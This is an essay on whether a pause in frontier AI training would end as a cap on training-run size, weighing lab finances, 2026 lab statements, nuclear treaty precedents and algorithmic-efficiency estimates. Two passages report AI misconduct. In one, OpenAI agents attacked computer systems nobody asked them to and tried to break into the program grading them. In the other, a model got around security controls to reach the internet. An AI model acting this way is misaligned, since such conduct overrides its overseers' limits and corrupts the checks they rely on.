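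In the example, suppose that competition of this kind reduces the income from each serving unit from 4 to 3 in the second year of a halt. The company would then earn 57 and lose 43. Under a cap it could release better models, and if these raised the income to 5 per unit, it would earn 95 and lose 5. The company would then be 38 a year better off under the cap than under the halt. The incomes of 3 and 5 per unit are guesses, but the calculation shows that the cap's advantage depends on allowing models to keep getting better.

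Under a halt, 64 units of research chips would stand idle unless the company found another use for them. Under a cap, they would stay in use, but they would cost just as much and earn nothing until the research led to a product.

The cost of disrupting researchers' work is harder to estimate. Under a halt, a company could move some of them to safety work or to building products around existing models, but many would have little to do, and some might leave for a country outside the agreement. A cap would keep them employed in their own field. This benefits companies and may help with enforcement, because people with the skills to break a halt in secret would have legal jobs. However, several thousand of the field's most able people would also be looking for ways to get more from a run of the permitted size.

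Investors might have the most to lose. OpenAI was seeking money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), or about 25 times its annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion. Investors would pay that much only if they expected the company to grow. If a halt led them to value OpenAI at ten times its revenue, its value would fall by $750 billion, far more than many years of its operating losses. The fall would also make it harder for OpenAI to raise the outside money it needs to cover a shortfall of more than $10 billion a quarter. Anthropic is close to breaking even and has a large reserve, so it could do without new investors for much longer.

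Investors' expectations can fall without a limit on training. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that the annualised revenue OpenAI reported in October was $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier. A cap would preserve high valuations only as far as investors believed models would keep improving under it. They might well believe this, because a cap would not in itself forbid the self-improvement that Mowshowitz finds at the centre of Anthropic's plan.

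### Could customers use the idle chips?

Supporters of a halt also argue that it need not waste hardware. Chips that train models can generally also run them, so companies could rent the idle research chips to customers. In the example, the company needs only six more serving units at the old price to break even, and a halt would free 64.

Serving more customers requires more safeguards. If the company kept the present ratio of 4 safeguard units to 19 serving units, it could turn the 64 units into 53 for serving and 11 for safeguards. It would then have 72 serving units, almost four times as many as before. If customers bought everything on offer, the company would break even at an income of about 1.4 per unit, so it could cut prices by nearly two-thirds without losing money. Larsen and Dean consider a milder shift, in which 51% of computing serves customers and capability research keeps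 19%. The company would then earn 204 at the old price and break even at about half that price.

There are signs of unmet demand. Mills reports that Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it has underestimated its computing needs, and that it took on $5 billion of short-term capacity in a single quarter. Some of that capacity may have gone to research, which used about four times as much of Anthropic's computing budget as serving its models did in the first half of the year. Epoch AI attributes Anthropic's search for more chips to fast-growing demand for its models, and notes that SpaceX rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half in a quarter when it also cut prices.

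Anthropic's revenue grew at about the same rate, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. If demand kept growing by 47% a quarter at constant prices, customers would fill four times the serving capacity in about ten months. A company could bear the cost of partly idle chips for that long.

Growth would probably not continue at that rate during a halt. OpenAI's good quarter came with new models as well as lower prices, and much of the industry's growth has come from models that could do jobs their predecessors could not. With the models frozen, growth would depend on new uses for existing abilities and better tools around them. Developers would also all be trying to sell their spare capacity at the same time, while the chips they had already ordered kept arriving, so prices would probably fall steeply. Customers would benefit, which is an advantage of a halt over a cap, since a cap leaves the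 chips in research. The companies and their lenders would do less well. They would probably recover part of the cost of the idle hardware, but how much is uncertain.

### How little hardware a cap would idle

A cap would idle far fewer chips than a halt, because final training runs use only a small part of a developer's computing. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on rented computing in 2024. It took total spending from news reports and estimated the cost of the final training run for each model OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

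OpenAI spent about $500 million of its roughly $5 billion in research and development on final training runs, according to an estimate that Epoch AI repeated in March 2026. The other 90% paid for experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI did not release. The AI magazine Aigazine, citing the same estimate, attributes $400 million of the $500 million to GPT-4.5 alone. It also adds about $2 billion for serving customers, which makes final runs about 7% of the total.

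That share has probably fallen since. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research computing rose to a projected $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5, whose final training run was relatively small. Epoch AI has since found that other developers also spend more on experiments than on final runs. As a rough estimate for 2026, if GPT-6 Astra's final run took 100,000 chips for 116 days, it used about 280 million chip-hours. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the run would have cost $1.1 billion, or about 2% of OpenAI's computing budget for the year.

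AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older projection, put the share for training runs higher. It projected that a leading company would use about 20% of its computing in 2027 for training runs and 35% for experiments. Even with that split, most research computing would be outside the runs that a size cap governs.

In the example, final runs might take 6 of the 64 research units, based on Epoch AI's 10% figure. Suppose the company had planned to use all six for one run three times as large as the cap allows. It could still do a run at the cap with two of them. The cap would displace the other four, but the company could use them for two more runs at the cap or for experiments, so no chips would have to sit idle.

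### Is a cap cheap because it restrains little?

A rule that displaces only 4% of a company's computing could still hold back progress, so the share of spending is poor evidence that the rule is too weak. If the most important abilities appeared only in very large runs, banning those runs would prevent those abilities from appearing and make many of the preparatory experiments pointless, even though the runs took up only a small part of the budget.

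Later income is a better test. In the second year of the example, the company earns 5 per serving unit under a cap. If larger runs would have produced models that customers valued more highly, a company without a cap might earn 6 per unit, or 114 in total, so the cap would cost 19 a year. If larger runs would have added almost nothing, the company would earn about 5 per unit either way, and the cap would cost nothing. So if a cap costs little for years, it probably has not held back the abilities customers pay for.

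Some dangerous abilities have no commercial value. Helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, earns a company nothing, and developers pay for safeguards to prevent it. If larger runs mainly added knowledge of that kind, a cap could make the world safer at little commercial cost. But the abilities that most worry supporters of a halt are probably valuable too. A model that can carry out long programming projects without help is worth a great deal to customers, and it can also speed up the development of its successor. A cap that held back such models would cost their developers a lot of money.

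With GPT-5, OpenAI gave customers a better model from a smaller final training run, which is what one would expect if a cap did little economic harm and little to slow AI progress. But OpenAI chose that run freely, and a binding cap would also apply in years when a much larger run was the best way to improve models, as the company evidently thought when it trained Astra.

The cost of a cap would therefore probably rise with time. In the first year, the largest run that companies would otherwise attempt might be only a few times larger than the cap allows. After two years of growth at the fivefold annual rate seen since 2020, it would be 25 times larger, and companies would be paying for chips they had ordered partly for such runs. If size still matters by then, the cap would hold back some capability and cost developers a good deal of income. If better methods have made up the difference,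 the cap would still cost little, and models would be about as capable as they would have been without it.

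## Would those costs turn a pause into a cap?

The costs of a halt give one reason to expect that any serious attempt at a pause would end as a size cap. The argument has five steps:

1. A developer that stops training still owes rent, interest, salaries and minimum payments to its computing suppliers.
2. It can pay these only from sales to customers, who may leave if a rival has better models, or with money from investors, who expect growth.
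3. Governments need the developers' cooperation, because developers have the chips, the expertise and most of the information about their own training runs. Developers and their lenders therefore have a large say in any rule.
4. When the public demands a pause, they will press for the mildest rule that people will still accept as one.
5. A size cap is that rule. It stops the most visible thing, the ever larger run, and leaves sales, new products and most research alone.

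The fifth step is the doubtful one. In its first year, a halt that lets companies serve their existing models costs them no more than a cap, so the need to pay bills is a reason to reject a complete shutdown but not this kind of halt. Investors' hopes of growth are a reason to prefer the cap, because that growth depends on new models. But a company that only wanted the cheapest rule would choose one milder than a cap, such as a delay of a few weeks or a promise to stop at some future danger level.

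If the argument is right, companies should support limits that don't reduce their income and oppose limits that do, and the companies that would lose the most should want the weakest limits. Evidence against the argument would include companies voluntarily giving up sales, people with no money at stake preferring mild limits for other reasons, or a court or legislature imposing a halt over the industry's objections.

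### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*), and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

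The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that their letter does not call for a stop or a pause. Mowshowitz thinks this restraint won many of the signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, he credits the drafters with separating preparation for a slowdown from the slowdown itself, and with choosing the word "pacing" over "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown". They also left out the full extent of the danger as he sees it. He would have gone further, but doubts that a stronger letter could have attracted the same people.

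This fits the fourth step of the argument, since people whose careers depend on the companies agreed on a request they lost nothing by making, but it fits another explanation just as well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. A company in that position would refuse to stop on its own even if it had no debts, and it would ask a government to bind everyone. Companies will ask for a weak rule if the cost argument is right, and for a binding one if the prisoner's dilemma is the better explanation. The employees asked for the means to enforce a rule but did not say how strict it should be.

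Some people who would bear none of the cost also asked for pacing. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a joint pacing framework. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that the companies should work together until safety progress had clearly overtaken capability progress (New York State Assembly, 2026).

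### Amodei's case against stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development without stopping it. He was concerned, first, that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because models were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

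He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

He was blunter in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

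The second essay outlines a federal law with five elements. Companies would assess the risks of their frontier models, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test them, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A speed limit would restrict companies' use of new models in building better ones. The fifth is "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety has improved to match (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

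None of the five is a limit on the size of a training run. A model might cross a capability threshold after a run much smaller than today's largest, or stay below it after a far larger one. So Amodei has rejected a halt without proposing a cap, contrary to the prediction in the fifth step of the cost argument.

His essays do support the more general claim that commercial position matters. He blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" on safety, and one advantage he sees in coordinated pacing is that developers could do the necessary work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But this worry about losing ground to rivals would disappear if a halt bound all of them, while the rent and interest would still be due.

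### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic also acted on its own. It postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more, to better protect the model's parameters against theft and improve its alignment (how closely it follows human intentions and values). Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, and said the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security, and was moving more than a hundred others, including some of its most senior capability researchers.

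The delay did not affect Anthropic's current models, so customers could still buy everything it was already selling (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). The company's research also continued, because the delay covered only pre-training (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). Six weeks is also short compared with the long-term trend. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 20% in that time. But Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

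Investors seemed untroubled by the delay. Anthropic had joined the stock market on 19 November after selling $81 billion of shares, the largest such sale on record. When Amodei announced the delay eleven days later, the shares opened roughly 7% higher, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading, having fallen below their $83 issue price the week before.

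One morning's trading is weak evidence about investors' reasons. Weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption might also have moved the price. Still, shareholders did not treat a six-week delay as a serious loss. They might react very differently to a halt with no end date.

Some observers doubted that Anthropic's pause was real. In a LessWrong comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, which quotes the announcement, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone inside the company would expose a sham. In a separate comment, RogerDearnaley pointed out that moving so many researchers was itself costly. The evaluators Anthropic has begun to let in might be able to settle the question,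 but so far only Anthropic's own account is public.

Another measure from the same period is harder to reconcile with the cost argument. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. Eadicicco's (2026) headline, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, put this ahead of the training delay, and Constantin reports that some launches slipped as a result. A company would most want to keep selling its new models, and a cap would protect those sales while forbidding larger training runs. Anthropic instead held back sales of its newest models while planning to start its next run in January. If Nesov's guess about its size is right, that run would break a cap at today's level.

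Amodei said in October that Anthropic had already given up income by holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away customers under Chinese control, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Mowshowitz partly agrees, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not, and that it is not always obvious when the company had a real choice.

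OpenAI is a better test than Anthropic of whether debt prevents a pause, because it lost more than $10 billion in the third quarter, while Anthropic has just raised $81 billion and can ignore its creditors for a while. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. RogerDearnaley estimates that OpenAI lost about as much time to that autumn's safety problems as Anthropic did to its delay. OpenAI's proposals are also no weaker than Anthropic's. Pachocki's common limits would each hold until developers reached a safety milestone, however long that took, and on the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

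So far, the company with the larger losses has not asked for the milder rule. But the argument is about measures that last long enough to threaten a company's ability to pay its bills, and none of these lasted that long for either company.

### Reasons other than money

The other reasons for rejecting a halt do not all favour a cap. They also overlap with commercial interests, so it is hard to tell from a company's conduct which reason it acted on.

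The most common concern is competition with China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, raised it against Amodei's first essay, although Amodei had rejected a halt partly for the same reason. If a limit binds only American companies, China gains on them, but less under a cap than under a halt because the American companies can keep improving their models. This concern is therefore a reason to prefer a cap only when the limit is unilateral. It would not favour a cap or a halt under a treaty that China had joined and inspectors could enforce.

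A unilateral limit could later become international. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends replacing domestic pacing with international pacing as early as feasible. A limit on American companies might also slow China somewhat. RogerDearnaley thinks Chinese developers have relied on distillation (training a model on a better model's answers) and have begun to fall behind since American companies made it harder. Developers who learn from the leader's models would probably slow down if the leader did.

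The second reason is that a halt would postpone benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If companies could still serve existing models during a halt, it would delay only the benefits that need better models, and a cap would delay fewer of those. This favours a cap, but customers pay for many of the same benefits, so a company protecting its income would often choose the same rule as a sincere humanitarian.

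Last, safety research needs capable models to study. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that spending another year or two on alignment before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

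Safety researchers' need for capable models is now closer to an argument for a halt than against one. If today's models are good enough to learn from, researchers could spend the extra year or two studying them while nobody trained better ones, provided the rules let them run and modify existing models. The need for capable models would favour a cap only if researchers had already learned most of what they could from today's models, and Amodei's phrase implies that they are far from that point.

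### The politics of each kind of slowdown

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, opposes a pause for reasons unrelated to debt. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), he calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later from a worse position. In a ChinaTalk interview, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he also contrasts a pause, which he thinks would not work, with a coordinated slowdown, which might. He expects governments to try to slow AI soon and divides the possible methods into three kinds.

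Input limits restrict the resources that go into making AI better. A size cap is one, and so is Larsen and Dean's proposal to move chips from capability research to serving customers and safety work. Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has suggested that his company might shift computing from research to serving customers. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, would also rather see computing used for products than for AI self-improvement. But Leicht thinks companies could get round these limits fairly easily.

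Safety gates make further development conditional on meeting a standard, as Amodei's fifth principle would. They are harder to agree on because someone has to write the standard and judge whether a company has met it. Speed limits allow only a set amount of progress in a given period. Leicht sees them as a practical way to ban runaway self-improvement, since a company that attempted it would break the limit. He recommends using all three kinds in sequence. He also separates pacing from safety regulation in general, since a person could oppose heavy safety requirements and still want slower progress to give society more time to adapt.

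These preferences suggest a more exact version of the cost argument: each company favours the limit that would hurt it least. Leicht mentions the cynical view that Meta, which is better at distributing products than at research breakthroughs, would lose little by doing less research. Anthropic, which recruits on its reputation for safety, proposes safety gates. OpenAI proposes a limit on a score that, without an adjustment, makes Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. But each company also knows most about the measure it proposes, and that alone could explain the choice.

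Leicht warns the industry that frightened politicians will not wait for a refined method. If nobody has prepared one, he expects them to close a laboratory or two, ban the release of new models, or order companies to use all their chips to serve customers. That last order would halt training while keeping existing models in service. It would also suit the companies' creditors quite well, at least until customers wanted better models. Political panic and financial pressure could therefore together produce such a halt as easily as a cap.

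He also thinks AI enthusiasts have a selfish reason to support pacing, because the worst outcome for them is a government takeover of the industry after something goes wrong. A company that fears this might accept a stricter rule now than it would for financial reasons alone.

### People who want more than a cap

Many of the people pressing for limits bear none of the costs, and some have kept asking for much more than a cap. MIRI still wants to ban training runs above about a thousandth the size of Astra's. Larsen and Dean don't regard their own milder plan as final, and name MIRI's as one of two possible successors. Their plan would limit capability research to 15% of computing from January 2027, and they estimate that it would delay an explosion of self-improvement by about a year. They say this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year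 to put a more durable system in place.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal, a trade publication for insurers, reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about the danger to humanity. If the plaintiffs won, the companies would face a halt they had not negotiated. But judges usually weigh the harm to each side before ordering a company to stop an activity while a case is pending, so the companies could cite their debts and contracts in court too.

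*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year, it would be eleven times its present size by then.

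None of the three is law, so they are evidence only of what some legislators are willing to propose. Those legislators have not settled on a size cap. The measures Transformer describes deal mainly with testing, approval and the growth of capability. The government could apply them strictly enough to amount to a halt, or so loosely that they changed nothing.

Voters also seem to want slower progress. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC published a poll in October 2026 titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In an earlier survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for that position, so its figure deserves some caution. About 50,000 people had signed the 2025 call for a moratorium on superintelligence when the Center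 for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on it. These figures are weak evidence of whether people would prefer a cap to a halt, because someone who wants AI to develop more slowly could support either.

Other critics object to letting companies choose the pace at all. On the day Anthropic joined the stock market, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had said that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's best practice is far from adequate. He argues that liability cannot make companies careful enough, because their incentives do not match the public's. Amodei agrees that liability is not enough and asks for regulation as well, so here he and his critics differ mainly over what the law should require.

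The companies' present influence may not last. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before when the will was there. The third step of the cost argument assumes that a government needs the industry's consent, but after a disaster or a bad enough scare, a government might not ask for it.

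### A ceiling on nuclear tests

In arms control, governments have sometimes wanted to stop something and ended up limiting its size. American and Soviet diplomats had discussed a complete ban on nuclear tests since the late 1950s. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because they could not agree on how many inspections an underground ban would need.

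In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Its first article forbids underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. It also commits both countries to minimize the number of tests and to continue negotiating towards an end to all of them.

A threshold avoided the main obstacle to a complete ban, which was that seismographs in other countries could not easily tell small explosions from earthquakes. Very large explosions were easy to detect. A threshold also let the weapons laboratories keep working. When President Carter pursued a complete ban a few years later, the directors of the two main American laboratories met him to argue that they needed tests to be sure the weapons would work. One of them, Harold Agnew, later said that they had changed Carter's mind. The talks ended in 1980 without a treaty.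 The people who would have lost most from a ban pressed for continued testing, much as one would expect from the cost argument, although they were worried about their weapons rather than debts.

Nuclear testing and weapons development continued under the limit. It took effect only in March 1976, and both countries used the 21 months after the signing to carry out large tests. They then conducted several hundred more below the limit. American designers also developed weapons with yields far above it, by testing them at reduced power and calculating how they would perform at full power. The B83 bomb, which entered service in 1983, had a maximum yield of about 1.2 megatons, eight times the limit. AI developers could do something similar under a cap, since they already forecast the results of large training runs from small ones.

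This happened even though the treaty allowed only about 3% of the yield of the largest American underground test, which reached nearly five megatons in 1971. A cap at the level of today's largest training run would be much more permissive. The ceiling did not prevent a later ban, but countries only began signing a complete ban in 1996, 22 years after the threshold treaty and four years after the United States stopped testing. That ban has still not come into force.

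### Missiles with more warheads

The other case is closer to a freeze at the existing level. Under the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles, and to limit launchers on submarines. The agreement was to last five years while negotiators worked on a fuller one. Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace the missiles in their existing launchers, and the agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

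The effect is easy to calculate for American missiles on land. In 1969 the United States had 1,054 of them with one warhead each. By 1975 it had replaced 550 with the Minuteman III, which carried three:

550 × 3 + 504 × 1 = 2,154 warheads

The same number of launchers now carried more than twice as many warheads. The increase was larger at sea, where the new Poseidon missile usually carried about ten. The Soviet Union began deploying missiles with multiple warheads in the mid-1970s, and its largest, the SS-18, could carry ten.

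Negotiators counted launchers partly because satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction but could not see how many warheads a missile carried. Each side also wanted to keep its options open. The United States, which was ahead in multiple-warhead missiles, offered in 1970 to ban them only with on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected. The Soviet Union proposed banning their production but not their testing, which would have let it catch up. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had negotiated with the Soviet side through a private channel. He said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of such missiles would mean. The two countries had no treaty in force limiting the number of warheads until the 1990s.

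In both cases the parties limited a quantity that was easy to check, then improved whatever they had not limited. A cap on AI training would likewise limit the number of operations in a run but not the methods, the later training or the number of runs. Money had little to do with either result. Taxpayers paid for the weapons, which had no customers, and governments saved money by building fewer. So even if AI companies had no debts, governments might end up with a cap because they could check one and because neither side would give up an area in which it was ahead.

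The two cases were chosen because they ended as caps, so they cannot show that pauses usually end that way. In the same year as SALT I, governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons rather than capping their number. But those weapons were easier to give up because many generals had little use for them, and the Soviet Union kept developing them in secret.

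The comparison with AI fails in other respects. Both nuclear agreements had only two parties at first, each in control of its own arsenal, whereas AI models come from competing companies in several countries. Warheads did not help either side design better warheads, but AI models can help develop better models. By the 1970s both countries could already destroy each other, so negotiators were managing an existing danger, while supporters of an AI cap hope to prevent one from arising. A cap that allows continued improvement is much riskier when the improvement itself might create the danger.

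Engineers could also work out the worst case under SALT I, because a missile can lift only a certain weight and each warhead takes up part of it. AI has no known equivalent, so nobody can say how capable a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP could become if methods kept improving.

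## How fast would models improve if the largest run stopped growing?

Past rates of progress still give a rough idea of how quickly models would improve if the largest run stayed at 10²⁷ FLOP. The calculation uses effective compute:

E = C × A

Here C is the number of operations in the run and A is algorithmic efficiency. If developers need only a tenth of the operations they needed two years ago to get the same result, A has risen tenfold. A size cap freezes C for the largest run, so E then grows only as fast as A.

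### The delay at past rates of growth

For several years C grew about 4.5-fold a year and A about threefold. The first figure is the middle of the range that Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers gave for pre-training in 2025, and the second is a round number close to several published estimates. Together they mean that E grew 13.5-fold a year. Under a cap it would grow threefold. Because growth compounds, the time needed to repeat one year of the former progress is a ratio of logarithms:

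ln 13.5 / ln 3 = 2.60 / 1.10 ≈ 2.4 years

Five years under a cap would therefore bring about as much progress as two years used to.

This way of counting assumes that multiplying E by a given factor always adds about the same amount of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found roughly that pattern when they put 179 models on a single capability scale. Frontier models gained 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and better methods supplied about 0.30 units of that. With the size of runs fixed, better methods alone would have taken a little over 1.8 years to produce the same gain.

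The delay would also be shorter if runs would have grown more slowly without a cap. The latest doubling of the largest known run took 14 months, or about 1.8-fold growth a year. If that rate continued and A kept tripling each year, E would grow 5.4-fold a year without a cap, and a year of that progress would take only 1.5 years with one.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how fast the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year. Their 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8-fold and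 6.3-fold.

One reason for the wide interval is that better methods and larger runs arrived together, so a statistical fit can easily credit one with the effect of the other. The *Rosetta Stone* paper tries to avoid this by first measuring the effect of size alone. It uses three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models that Meta trained by the same recipe at different sizes. Capability rose by an average of 0.168 units each time the computation grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). After subtracting this effect from the scores of frontier models, Ho and colleagues were left with a rise of 0.297 units a year, which they put down to better methods. The yearly gain in A is then

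e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This sixfold estimate is based on twelve models from one company. It would be fourfold with only the Llama 2 models and twentyfold with only the Llama 3.1 models. The full range is from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

*Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses that paper's figures to attribute 46% of the growth in time horizons to better methods, with a range of 31% to 71%. If better methods were the only source of growth, a year's growth at the current pace would take 2.2 years (one divided by 46%), with a range of 1.4 to 3.2.

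Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, also pooled four estimates of efficiency and got a gain of 2.5 times a year. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the falling price of running openly published models at a fixed level of skill, because the paper is mainly about the cost of running AI researchers. The pooled figure therefore only partly measures training efficiency.

The table assumes that C would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year.

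| Estimate | Yearly growth in A | Years under a cap for one year of uncapped progress |
|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 3 | 2.4 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 2.5 (1.8 to 3.6) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.6 (2.0 to 37) | 2.2 (1.4 to 3.2) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 (1 to 50) | 1.8 (from 1.4 to no progress at all) |
| Tadepalli's pool, 2026 | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | 2.6 (1.7 to 4.6) |

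The central estimates fall between 1.8 and 2.6 years, which is closer together than their ranges suggest. But all of them use data from 2025 or earlier and a single value of A for runs of every size.

### Do the gains depend on larger runs?

If new methods save more computation in large runs than in small ones, part of the measured growth in A is a result of growth in C, and a cap would stop that part too. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect. They measured the contributions of individual inventions to try to account for an estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

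The researchers took a small modern language model, replaced its improved parts with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements each reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for inventions they had not tested, they could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold for small runs.

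They then trained several designs at a range of sizes. One was a modern Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Another was a Transformer without most of the improvements made since 2017, and the third was an LSTM, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced. The two Transformers improved with size at almost the same rate, so the later improvements were worth about as much in large runs as in small ones. The LSTM fell further behind as the runs grew. It needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern Transformer to reach one level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower level.

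Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to estimate that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the size of runs common in 2017. For a typical notable run in 2023, which used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they estimate a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers. Developers had also learned to balance model size against the amount of data, which gave another 3.7-fold gain at that size. With smaller improvements included, the total gain is about 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers and the better balance of model size and data, whose gains both depend on the size of the run, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

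The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and frontier models have had hundreds of billions or more. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in scaling is wrong by a quarter in either direction, but a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap further. The team didn't test different training data or methods newer than 2023. Their total is also lower than the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5.

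Even if some efficiency gains depend on the size of the run, a cap would stop only some of them. Suppose a new design cuts the computation needed tenfold in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and a hundredfold in a run of 10²⁷. A developer who adopts it at the smaller size and then scales up will see the saving grow from tenfold to a hundredfold without making another discovery. A cap at 10²⁷ would prevent any further growth of this kind. But the developer would keep the hundredfold saving, and could still look for another design that worked better at 10²⁷.

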